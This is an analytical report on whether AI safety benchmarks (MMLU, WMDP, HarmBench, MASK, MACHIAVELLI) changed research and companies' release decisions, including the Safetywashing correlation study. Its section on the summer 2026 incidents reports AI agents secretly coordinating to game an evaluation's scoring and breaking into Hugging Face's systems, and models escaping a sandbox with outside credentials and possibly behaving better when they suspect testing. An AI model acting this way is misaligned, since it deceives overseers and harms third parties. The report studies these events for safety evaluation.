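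The Center's prize competition, SafeBench, is a less likely cause of the follow-up work. *Race to the Top*, the summary of Duan's argument for safety benchmarks, recommends prizes and workshops to get more benchmarks built. In a round after the one Duan mentioned, the Center divided $250,000 among eight winners, announced in 2025. The three top prizes of $50,000 each went to Cybench, a test of hacking skills; AgentDojo, which checks whether AI agents obey instructions an attacker has planted in the material they read; and BackdoorLLM, on hidden triggers in language models. The prizes were for building new benchmarks, so they gave nobody a direct reason to develop an unlearning method or run HarmBench.

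It isn't clear how much the prizes helped the winners either. Government AI safety institutes had run both Cybench and AgentDojo before the Center announced the results, so both had important users without the award. But the competition had opened in early 2024, and the chance of a prize may have encouraged some teams to start or finish a benchmark, though only the teams could say whether they would have built it anyway.

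Free computing probably matters more for some kinds of research than for others. A university group can run an unlearning experiment on Zephyr-7B with modest equipment, especially if the method adjusts only a few layers. A group training many large models to refuse harmful requests would benefit much more from the Center's computers.

Some of the Center's benchmarks did better than others, more likely because of the benchmarks or their subjects than because of the Center's general support. The Center released MACHIAVELLI in April 2023, HarmBench in February 2024 and WMDP a month later. All three had its backing and some of the same authors, so they shared much of the same reputation, but their later use looks very different.

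Reputation and timing better explain the contrast with ETHICS. In 2020 Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and few people outside the field had heard of language models. By early 2024 he ran a well-known organisation, and ChatGPT had made chatbot safety a public concern. ETHICS might have attracted far more researchers if the same team had released it four years later.

Researchers usually thank whoever gave them money or computing time, so a fairly easy way to separate some of these causes would be to count how many of the papers that use WMDP or HarmBench acknowledge the Center. If most do, its support may have mattered as much as its benchmarks. If few do, and few of their authors have worked with Hendrycks, there would be a much stronger case that the benchmarks attracted people by themselves.

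## Do AI companies report these benchmarks when they release models?

Academics can develop safety methods on small open models, but only the companies that train the leading models can build those methods into the systems most people use. If Hendrycks's benchmarks influence these companies, their release documents should at least include the scores. The documents have regularly included scores for two of his capability benchmarks, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, but have included scores for his safety benchmarks less often. Companies that explain a release decision mostly cite their own tests and the findings of outside evaluators.

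### How MMLU became a standard line

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for American graduate-school and medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

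Most earlier language benchmarks came with thousands of training examples. MMLU supplied five sample questions per subject, which a researcher could paste into the prompt. This suited GPT-3, which OpenAI had described a few months earlier, because it could pick up a task from a few examples. MMLU, unlike ETHICS, also needed no reworking when researchers stopped training a model on each test.

The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the smaller versions did little better than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts answering questions in their own fields would score about 89.8%. MMLU therefore had the known floor, known ceiling and low starting scores that Hendrycks later recommended, and its metric was plain accuracy.

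AI companies soon used MMLU to show that their models were improving in general. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a score of 60% for its model Gopher in 2021. The next year it trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla scored 67.5%, and DeepMind put that result in the abstract of its paper as evidence that training a smaller model on more text was better. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023.

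That December, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to beat the human experts. Google apparently cared enough about a few extra points to use a special testing procedure, in which the model reasoned through each question 32 times and gave the majority answer when enough of the attempts agreed. With the usual five examples and a single answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which was lower than GPT-4's score.

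None of this shows that MMLU changed what the companies were working on, since they wanted generally capable models anyway. There is better evidence that MMLU affected how they trained their models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), found that models from after November 2023 beat older models trained with similar compute by about seven points on MMLU. When they gave all the models the same extra training on similar questions, the advantage disappeared. The newer models had probably seen more material resembling the test, whether or not their developers had MMLU in mind. If so, MMLU and similar benchmarks moved some effort towards answering exam questions, a much smaller change than moving it to a neglected problem.

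### Why developers moved on

By the summer of 2024, MMLU could no longer separate the leading models. Developers reported 88.7% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 88.6% for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The 0.1-point difference is about 14 questions, which is less than the standard error of each score (about 0.27 points).

The test also had mistakes. Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of the questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or wording that allowed two answers. In the virology section, they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every flawed one would score 93.5%, so the best models in 2024 were within about five points of a practical ceiling. The questions had also been on the internet for four years, so models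 may have memorised some of them.

Developers moved to variants of MMLU before they abandoned it. MMLU-Pro has harder questions and up to ten options for each, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%. MMLU-Redux corrects errors in MMLU. The leading American companies kept reporting translated versions the longest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported one when they released Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. By then they were using it to show that a model worked well in many languages, and Humanity's Last Exam had replaced MMLU as the difficult general exam.

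Launch announcements have since relied less on exams of any kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with work the models did before release, including a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and the design of three working electronic devices. The post also has a section on performance, but these examples come before any test scores.

### What six developers reported

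The table covers one 2025 model from each of six developers. A benchmark counts as reported if a score appeared in the model's card, technical report or launch announcement. All six developers have since released newer models, so the table shows which tests had entered release documents by 2025, not what model cards contain in late 2026. A dash is weaker evidence than a yes, because developers scatter their results over many documents and run some tests without publishing the scores.

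| Benchmark | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | xAI, Grok 4 | DeepSeek, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU or a variant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| MATH (competition problems) | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, with an update |
| WMDP | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as multiple choice | – | Yes | – |
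| HarmBench | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, in a later paper |
| MACHIAVELLI | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MASK | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

Some version of MMLU appears for five of the six models and Humanity's Last Exam for four. Of the safety benchmarks by Hendrycks and his collaborators, WMDP appears for two models, HarmBench and MASK for one each, and MACHIAVELLI for none.

HarmBench is the surprising case because so many researchers use it. The likely reason is that companies have their own sets of harmful requests, written to match their rules. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a standard set of in-house evaluations on topics from the company's usage policy, as well as on users' well-being and political bias. A company with such a set learns little from running a public one, but when it doesn't run one, outsiders can't compare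 its models with a competitor's.

WMDP appears twice in the release documents, as an estimate of how much a model knows about dangerous subjects. This doesn't show that companies took up unlearning, the problem WMDP was mainly built for. Companies deal with dangerous knowledge mostly by blocking requests. When a user asks Claude Fable 5.2 for something in a prohibited area of biology, for instance, a classifier stops the request and a less capable model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Unlearning would remove the knowledge even for the biologists Anthropic has approved to use Mythos, the version with looser restrictions.

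xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used more of Hendrycks's safety benchmarks than any of the others. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) ties its tests to the company's Risk Management Framework, which deals with malicious use and loss of control. That framework contains the clearest example of a public safety benchmark with a formal role in release decisions. It says that xAI will keep a model's rate of dishonesty on MASK below one in two.

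Grok 4 met the requirement by lying on 43% of MASK's questions. Its successor, Grok 4.1, lied on up to 49%, and xAI released that as well. A model could therefore become noticeably less honest and still pass. The rule would have stopped a worse model, but there is no sign that it has changed a decision so far.

Hendrycks has also advised xAI on safety since 2023, for a nominal salary. The company may have chosen MASK and WMDP because they were well designed, or because their co-author was advising it. Google has no such tie to him, so its use of WMDP is better evidence that the benchmark attracted a developer without his influence.

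### Counts across more models

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but they report results on responsible-AI benchmarks inconsistently. "Responsible AI" is broader than safety in Hendrycks's sense, since it includes fairness, for example.

Companies also differ greatly in how many evaluations they report on the same subject. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers' tests for dangerous abilities. For biology and chemistry, it credited Anthropic with more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and found none for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's evaluations included a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon and an exercise in which the consultancy Deloitte tried to get dangerous help from the model.

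*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest count so far, brought together 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from leaderboards, papers and company reports. There are about 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, and the results cover fewer than 3% of them, even if no two results are for the same pair. A reader comparing two models on a particular test will therefore usually find at least one score missing.

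For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark that have a result, only one organisation has reported it, and that organisation isn't always the developer. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may come from legitimate variations in procedure, as with the two scores for Gemini Ultra, but readers often can't tell, because 96.5% of results lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as how the evaluator set up the prompt. When a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties supplied 16.6% of those details and the developers supplied none.

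If two companies report WMDP under different conditions, a difference between their scores is weak evidence of whose method is better. The count doesn't separate safety benchmarks from capability benchmarks, so we can't tell from it whether the problem is more common with one kind than the other.

Many developers build products on models that anyone can download, and these models have cards too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specific to safety. A keyword search found terms related to information security in 288 cards and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256.

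These numbers look high beside the table because they count any mention of a risk, even if the card reports no test. A card that includes only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" counts towards the total, and Chae and colleagues found that such general disclaimers were common. A downstream developer can't learn from them how often the model produces harmful content or under what sort of pressure.

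The amount of safety language depended mostly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google used more of it, while those for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, used less. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Isabella Duan expected companies to invest in safety scores once customers cared about them. If customers already cared, the cards for the most popular models would probably contain more safety language, but they don't. This evidence is only indirect, because many people download open models for research, and no one knows how they would react to a good safety score.

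*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) gathers the published results for two models, as examples of what a fuller comparison might find. The first, a small model from the OLMo 2 family made by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had scores on nine capability benchmarks, including 61.3% on MMLU, and one overall safety score of 80.6, with no metric stated. The second, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, had eleven capability scores and no safety score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Alibaba, because a "base" model has not yet been trained to refuse requests, so developers have less reason to test its refusals. Neither model had a published risk assessment by a third party.

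The format of the model card may contribute to the imbalance. Google researchers proposed it in 2019, before general-purpose chatbots existed. Dhar and colleagues point out that the template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests. Leading companies have responded by publishing separate, much longer safety documents.

AI companies' willingness to publish has changed quickly. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' abilities and limitations. Google said a card was coming. In autumn 2026, it published a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length). He approved of the extra detail but often couldn't tell what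 the scores meant. He also noticed that Google switched which older model it compared Argon with, always in a way that made Argon look better.

### What a published score is for

A company can use a benchmark score to guide training, to advertise a model or to decide whether to release it, and readers can't tell which from the published number. For example, engineers might have checked a model's MMLU score every day for six months, or run the test once for the press release.

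A cybersecurity benchmark result can be both a selling point and a safety warning. Two weeks after making Argon widely available, Google announced another model, Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) described in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as having state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* lists its results, including 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. A high score appeals to companies that want to find weaknesses in their own software, but it is also a warning about what criminals could do. Google initially limited Carbon to a select group of security experts.

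Companies also advertise their models with in-house tests. Anthropic promoted Claude Mythos 5.2 with a benchmark of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. The model found 89.6% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 had found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. Outsiders can't easily repeat such a test, but the company can design it around the abilities its customers pay for.

A score influences a release decision only if a different score would have led to a different decision. Outsiders can judge this using a standard from Saman Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which says that a reader should be able to follow a card from the measured behaviour to the safety claim, then to the precautions and the risk that remains. If a step is missing, the reader can't tell what the test contributed to the company's conclusion.

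For ordinary products, bad scores seem to matter more than good ones. In interviews, Hardy and colleagues found that a low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score didn't guarantee deployment. Most of the product teams wanted further tests built around their own use of the model. A safety benchmark could be useful in the same limited way, by catching clearly unacceptable models. But people outside the company usually wouldn't hear about it, because a model that fails an internal check may never get a public model card.

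### Which tests change release decisions

When OpenAI tested the safety of its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it found that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. In response, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

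This is what Hendrycks would want, since someone measured a safety property, saw it get worse and responded. It also concerns the problem that HarmBench covers. But OpenAI names no public benchmark in its summary of the change, so the company's private tests may well have prompted it. HarmBench could still have helped indirectly by making such tests more common or better, though that would be very hard to trace.

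Tests had a larger effect on GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company first suspected, and after further evaluations concluded, that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level, and it needed stronger safeguards as a result. So evaluations can lead a company to spend effort on safety. These evaluations tested a dangerous capability, though, and OpenAI based its conclusion on a body of evidence rather than one score.

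Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) suggests the same order of importance. Its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks gives about five pages to assessing whether the model has reached a critical capability level. "Additional static evaluations", meaning fixed sets of questions, get about one page, followed by a page on independent testing. Page counts are a crude measure, but the word "additional" also suggests that these evaluations are secondary. WMDP is a fixed set of questions, and a company will learn more about whether a model could help someone make a weapon by watching people try to plan one with its help than by using such a set.

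Anthropic did roughly that for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, expert teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a technical problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days when teams did the same exercise with Opus 5.5.

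However, no report had scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, at which a model could in practice replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. A multiple-choice score could not have shown that a model was helpful but had poor judgement in the same piece of work.

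Thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have changed it. He described the company's procedure as gathering a lot of data and going by its general impression. A public benchmark with a fixed limit has an advantage here. Anyone can check whether a model breaks xAI's rule on MASK, though the rule may be too generous.

Outside evaluators have a larger role in the recent cards than public safety benchmarks do. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves) and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. An evaluator with early access can raise a problem while the company still has time to fix it. Evaluators can also keep their questions secret, so developers can't train on them.

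But the company can disagree with an evaluator's findings. A few days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for accelerating research. Thezvi thought this was indefensible. Anthropic has some defence because METR's estimate applied to a more advanced internal model, but he considers the two models fairly close in ability.

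The company also has a lot of control over the testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain that developers grant private access through individual contracts, with terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Most third-party assessments lack even that access and rely on public information. Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors to have a right to see confidential material, so that companies no longer evaluate themselves. Public benchmarks already solve part of this problem because anyone who can use a model can run them without permission, but people who run them still can't tell whether the company left out a bad result of its own.

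### The incidents of summer 2026

While companies were weighing these tests, incidents outside the benchmarks gave them a stronger reason to act. In July 2026, during an evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board they weren't supposed to have. According to Barres and colleagues, the agents were trying to game the evaluation's scoring and ended up breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also disclosed incidents of its own from cybersecurity evaluations.

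In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This is clearly redirected effort, because the engineers had been doing something else and the company explained why they stopped. None of the evidence about Hendrycks's benchmarks is as direct. For example, the researchers who added WMDP to their unlearning experiments mostly kept working on unlearning.

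The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It made the change in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and gave the recent disclosures as the reason. In the same card, it described the results of its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with the previous model, but did not cite them as a reason for the change.

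No public safety benchmark is known to have led a company to reassign anywhere near 150 people. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical may have required comparable work, since the company had to build stronger safeguards, but the rating was based on a wider set of evaluations, and OpenAI hasn't said how many people it reassigned. When a benchmark shows that a model would lie or attack a system under test conditions, a company can blame the artificial test. A break-in is harder to dismiss because it has a victim and attracts the press and regulators.

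The comparison is limited in two ways. First, some of the 150 engineers went to work on reliability and privacy, which have little to do with what Hendrycks's benchmarks measure. Second, companies announce large reorganisations but rarely announce that a few researchers changed projects because of a test result, so many small effects of benchmarks could go unnoticed.

A benchmark may also be most useful after an incident, when a company has people ready to work on a problem and needs a way to measure their progress. Anthropic tested its recent models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain an agent. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

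That is a very large improvement in about five months, on behaviour close to what caused the incidents. If the summer's incidents led Anthropic to train against this kind of escape, then the test was the target of that work but not the reason for it. The newest models were also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect they were being evaluated, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they think they are being watched.

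The Center for AI Safety released CheatBench in September 2026, two months after AI agents broke into a company while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The break-in gave companies and academics an obvious reason to study cheating whether or not they run CheatBench, so it will be hard to credit the benchmark with any growth in that research.

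## Does a better score on a safety benchmark mean a safer model?

CheatBench will help only if agents that score well on it also cheat less in real use. Every benchmark in Hendrycks's plan depends on a similar link between scores and real behavior. If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, attracting more researchers to it wastes more effort. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely reflected general capability. Hendrycks supplied the idea for the study and is its senior author, and two of the benchmarks that did badly are his own.

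Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Suppose a company trains a larger model that scores higher on a truthfulness test than its previous one, and announces that the new model is safer. If any larger model would have gained as much, the higher score is evidence only of greater general capability.

### How closely does safety follow capability?

Ren and colleagues first needed a single measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including Hendrycks's MMLU and MATH. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the measure.

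They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight on that benchmark, the model's capability score is

$$C_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

The squares of the 12 weights add up to 1, so if the weights were all equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would have a capability score of about 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56, for a very small model in the Qwen1.5 family, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results.

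The next step was to see whether the models came in the same order on a safety benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and no models tie, the correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. On one safety benchmark they rank 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 2, so the rank correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. On another safety benchmark they rank 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences from the capability ranks add up to 26, and the correlation is −0.3. Someone who knew only the capability ranks could predict the first safety ranking almost perfectly but would do badly at predicting the second.

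Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage. They reverse any score for which lower is better, so a positive correlation always means that more capable models look safer. The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level ranks models much as another capability benchmark would. Ren and colleagues class any correlation below 40%, including a negative one, as low.

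They also compared safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the 12 benchmarks they chose to measure capability. The results were usually similar. For ETHICS, Hendrycks's test of moral judgement, the correlation was 82.2% with capability and 81.6% with computation.

### The benchmarks that followed capability

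| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Predicting ordinary moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, with jailbreaks written by people | Refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
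| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

In a separate analysis of image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 97.9% between accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult photographs. The study reflected poorly on some of Hendrycks's earlier work, since he had helped build both ImageNet-A and ETHICS. His later benchmarks did better. That result is convenient for the Center for AI Safety, but Ren and colleagues released their code, so anyone can check it.

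ImageNet-A probably follows capability so closely because its builders kept the pictures that classifiers of the time got wrong, and a better classifier gets more of them right. ANLI, a language test that people wrote to fool the leading models of its day, has a correlation of 81.5% with capability, perhaps for the same reason. Ren and colleagues think both tests may once have measured something distinct from capability. The Center advises builders to lower starting scores by removing whatever current systems can already do, but a builder who does this may end up with a harder test of general ability.

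The overall figure for ETHICS doesn't show how much its parts differ. The correlation is 75.0% for the part on well-being and 38.8% for the part on duties, which is low by Ren and colleagues' standard. But most of ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong. Models learn this along with everything else people write about, and a model that knows lying is wrong can still lie.

MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what models do, and more capable chat models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between knowledge and behaviour may explain these results, but they warn readers never to rely on such distinctions without measuring. They argue that verbal reasoning is a poor guide to which benchmarks correlate with capability, and for most areas of safety they list plausible arguments on both sides. However, the distinction between knowledge and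 behaviour correctly sorts most of the benchmarks in the table, and the paper doesn't show how often intuition fails, because researchers weren't asked to predict the correlations in advance.

A strong negative correlation between capabilities and safety scores can reflect a real problem with the models rather than a flaw in the benchmark. On WMDP, the negative correlation follows almost directly from the scoring, because a model that knows more biology has more hazardous knowledge and so gets a lower safety score. This makes WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing, since a company can't raise its score by making a model more capable. But a very small model that knows little about anything would get a high safety score, so researchers who use WMDP also check MMLU.

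HarmBench shows that a correlation can also depend on how developers train their models. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. A more capable base model is probably just better at doing whatever someone asks. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, which seems to weaken the correlation.

### Two ways to score the same answers

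A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it is 70% sure of, about 70% are right. One common measure of this, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the probabilities a model gave and what turned out to be true. Let $c$ be the model's confidence and $p(c)$ the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Ren and colleagues split the score into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(c)(1-p(c))\big]$$

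A lower score is better. The first part of the score measures calibration. The second part gets smaller as the model's answers become more accurate, whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. It is perfectly calibrated, so the first part of its score is 0, and the second is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. Its first part is about 0.008 and its second is 0.09, for a total of about 0.10. The overconfident model gets a much better Brier score.

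The alternative is calibration error, the square root of the first part alone. It is 0 for the modest model and 0.09 for the overconfident one, so it ranks them in the opposite order. When Ren and colleagues ranked chat models on MMLU questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. (These correlations are with accuracy on MMLU, not with the capability score.) A research group that competes on the Brier score can therefore win by making its model more accurate, even if the model gets no better at judging its own uncertainty.

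The contrast is a little less clear on other question sets. The correlation for calibration error was 38.6% on medical questions and 47.9%, above the 40% line, on questions about everyday physical reasoning. Both were still far lower than the correlations for the Brier score.

TruthfulQA has the same problem. When models write their own answers and a judge marks only whether they are true, the score's correlation with capability among chat models is 32.8%, but a model can do well by saying "I have no comment". When the score also counts how informative the answers are, the correlation rises to 72.9%. This second score is more useful to a customer, but it again mixes honesty with knowledge.

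### Does it matter if the model stays the same?

The Brier score is much less misleading when a researcher compares calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy may hardly change. The same is true of other benchmarks that correlate with capability. Suppose scores on the laboratory-safety test rise with capability across 26 models, and a team then trains one of them further on chemical hazards. If its score goes from 71.5% to 80% while its MMLU score stays the same, general capability is unlikely to explain the gain, however high the correlation across models.

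Knowledge of hazardous biology rises with capability, but the unlearning method CUT sharply lowered one model's WMDP biology score and barely changed its MMLU score, though these scores don't show whether it really removed the knowledge. So a high capabilities correlation is a good reason to distrust comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that a method is worthless when it improves the safety score of one fixed model.

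Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could avoid safetywashing by holding the model fixed or by using a measure that adjusts for capability, but they doubt that people will keep to such norms. Their example is research on corrupted photographs, the subject of Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C. Early work proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that followed it more closely. Ren and colleagues cite the 2021 paper on CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text.

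A simple way to control for ability is to look at how much accuracy a classifier loses when the pictures are corrupted:

$$\text{accuracy on corrupted pictures} = \text{accuracy on clean pictures} - \text{loss from corruption}$$

Suppose an older classifier gets 70% of clean pictures right and 50% of corrupted ones, a loss of 20 points. A newer one gets 85% and 62%, a loss of 23 points. The newer classifier does better on corrupted pictures because it is better at recognising pictures in general, but corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more. Researchers who report only accuracy on corrupted pictures would record a 12-point gain in robustness.

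This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Accuracy on corrupted pictures is a good measure of robustness when researchers compare methods on similar classifiers, because most of the difference in accuracy then comes from how well each method handles corruption. But if researchers can raise accuracy any way they like, they can use a larger classifier or more data, and we can no longer tell from the score whether anyone has made progress on robustness. This can happen without cheating, since someone who wants a classifier for a real product may reasonably care more about its accuracy in the rain than about how much accuracy it loses there.

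A change of norms in one field is weak evidence that norms erode in general. Ren and colleagues say that researchers in out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data) still commonly hold the model fixed. They expect the pressure to grow when a measure becomes popular. That is plausible, and it is a particular problem for Hendrycks, who wants to make safety benchmarks popular.

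Instructions from a benchmark's builders may not help much either. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes deliberately ambiguous questions. In one, a doctor has two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model is asked which has had healthy habits recently. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. For comparison, the builders also wrote versions that supply the missing information. Capability had a correlation of −37.3% with scores on the ambiguous questions and 76.8% with scores on the versions with an answer, because those mostly test reading. According to Ren and colleagues, the builders made the purpose of the second set clear, but Google still presented a higher score on it as a safety result in its report on the Gemma models.

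They prefer to build the control into the measure, as calibration error does. This is better than relying on good behaviour, but it isn't always possible. Subtracting one accuracy from another is easy, but a researcher measuring honesty has to work out which part of the score comes from knowledge. MASK, which the Center released the following year, does this by first asking each model what it believes.

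### What the correlations leave open

The claim that scores on about half of the benchmarks correlate with capability depends on which ones Ren and colleagues chose to call safety benchmarks. They included GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A typical experiment might test whether a person who isn't a physicist can get the right answer by questioning an AI system that might be wrong. The questions have to be hard, and the result depends on how well the person does with the system's help. More capable models get more of the questions right by themselves, but that isn't evidence against the experiment.

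Ren and colleagues respond that current tests of oversight methods don't separate safety from general capability, and that much of the work amounts to improving accuracy on exams. They may be right about some of that work, but they would need to examine the experiments to show it, because a correlation between raw exam scores isn't enough.

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure a real safety property. If larger models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, a better TruthfulQA score means a safer model in that respect. Ren and colleagues advise working on something else in such cases, because companies will fix the problem anyway as they build larger models. This is sensible if the problem goes away fast enough, but a failure rate could fall steadily as models grow and still be too high when hospitals start using them. Greater capability also increases a model's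 knowledge of weapons, so a model can become safer in one way and more dangerous in another.

The sample of 26 chat models was fairly small for conclusions about individual benchmarks. If the models were independent, the usual approximation would put the true correlation between about 62% and 92% for ETHICS, and between about −75% and −12% for MACHIAVELLI. The real uncertainty is greater because eight of the models belong to the Qwen1.5 family and differ mainly in size. The broad contrast between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI still holds, but small differences between benchmarks mean very little.

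MACHIAVELLI scores barely changed from model to model, so their correlation with capability reflects small differences between models that behaved in much the same way. The correlation for its count of ethical violations was 8.3% among base models and about −53% among chat models. These results don't establish that greater capability makes agents behave worse.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, though they did find OpenAI's GPT-4o much more capable than the open models. Leading models are now far more capable than GPT-4o, and developers train them differently. The correlations could easily have changed, as they seem to have for ImageNet-A. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again as training methods change.

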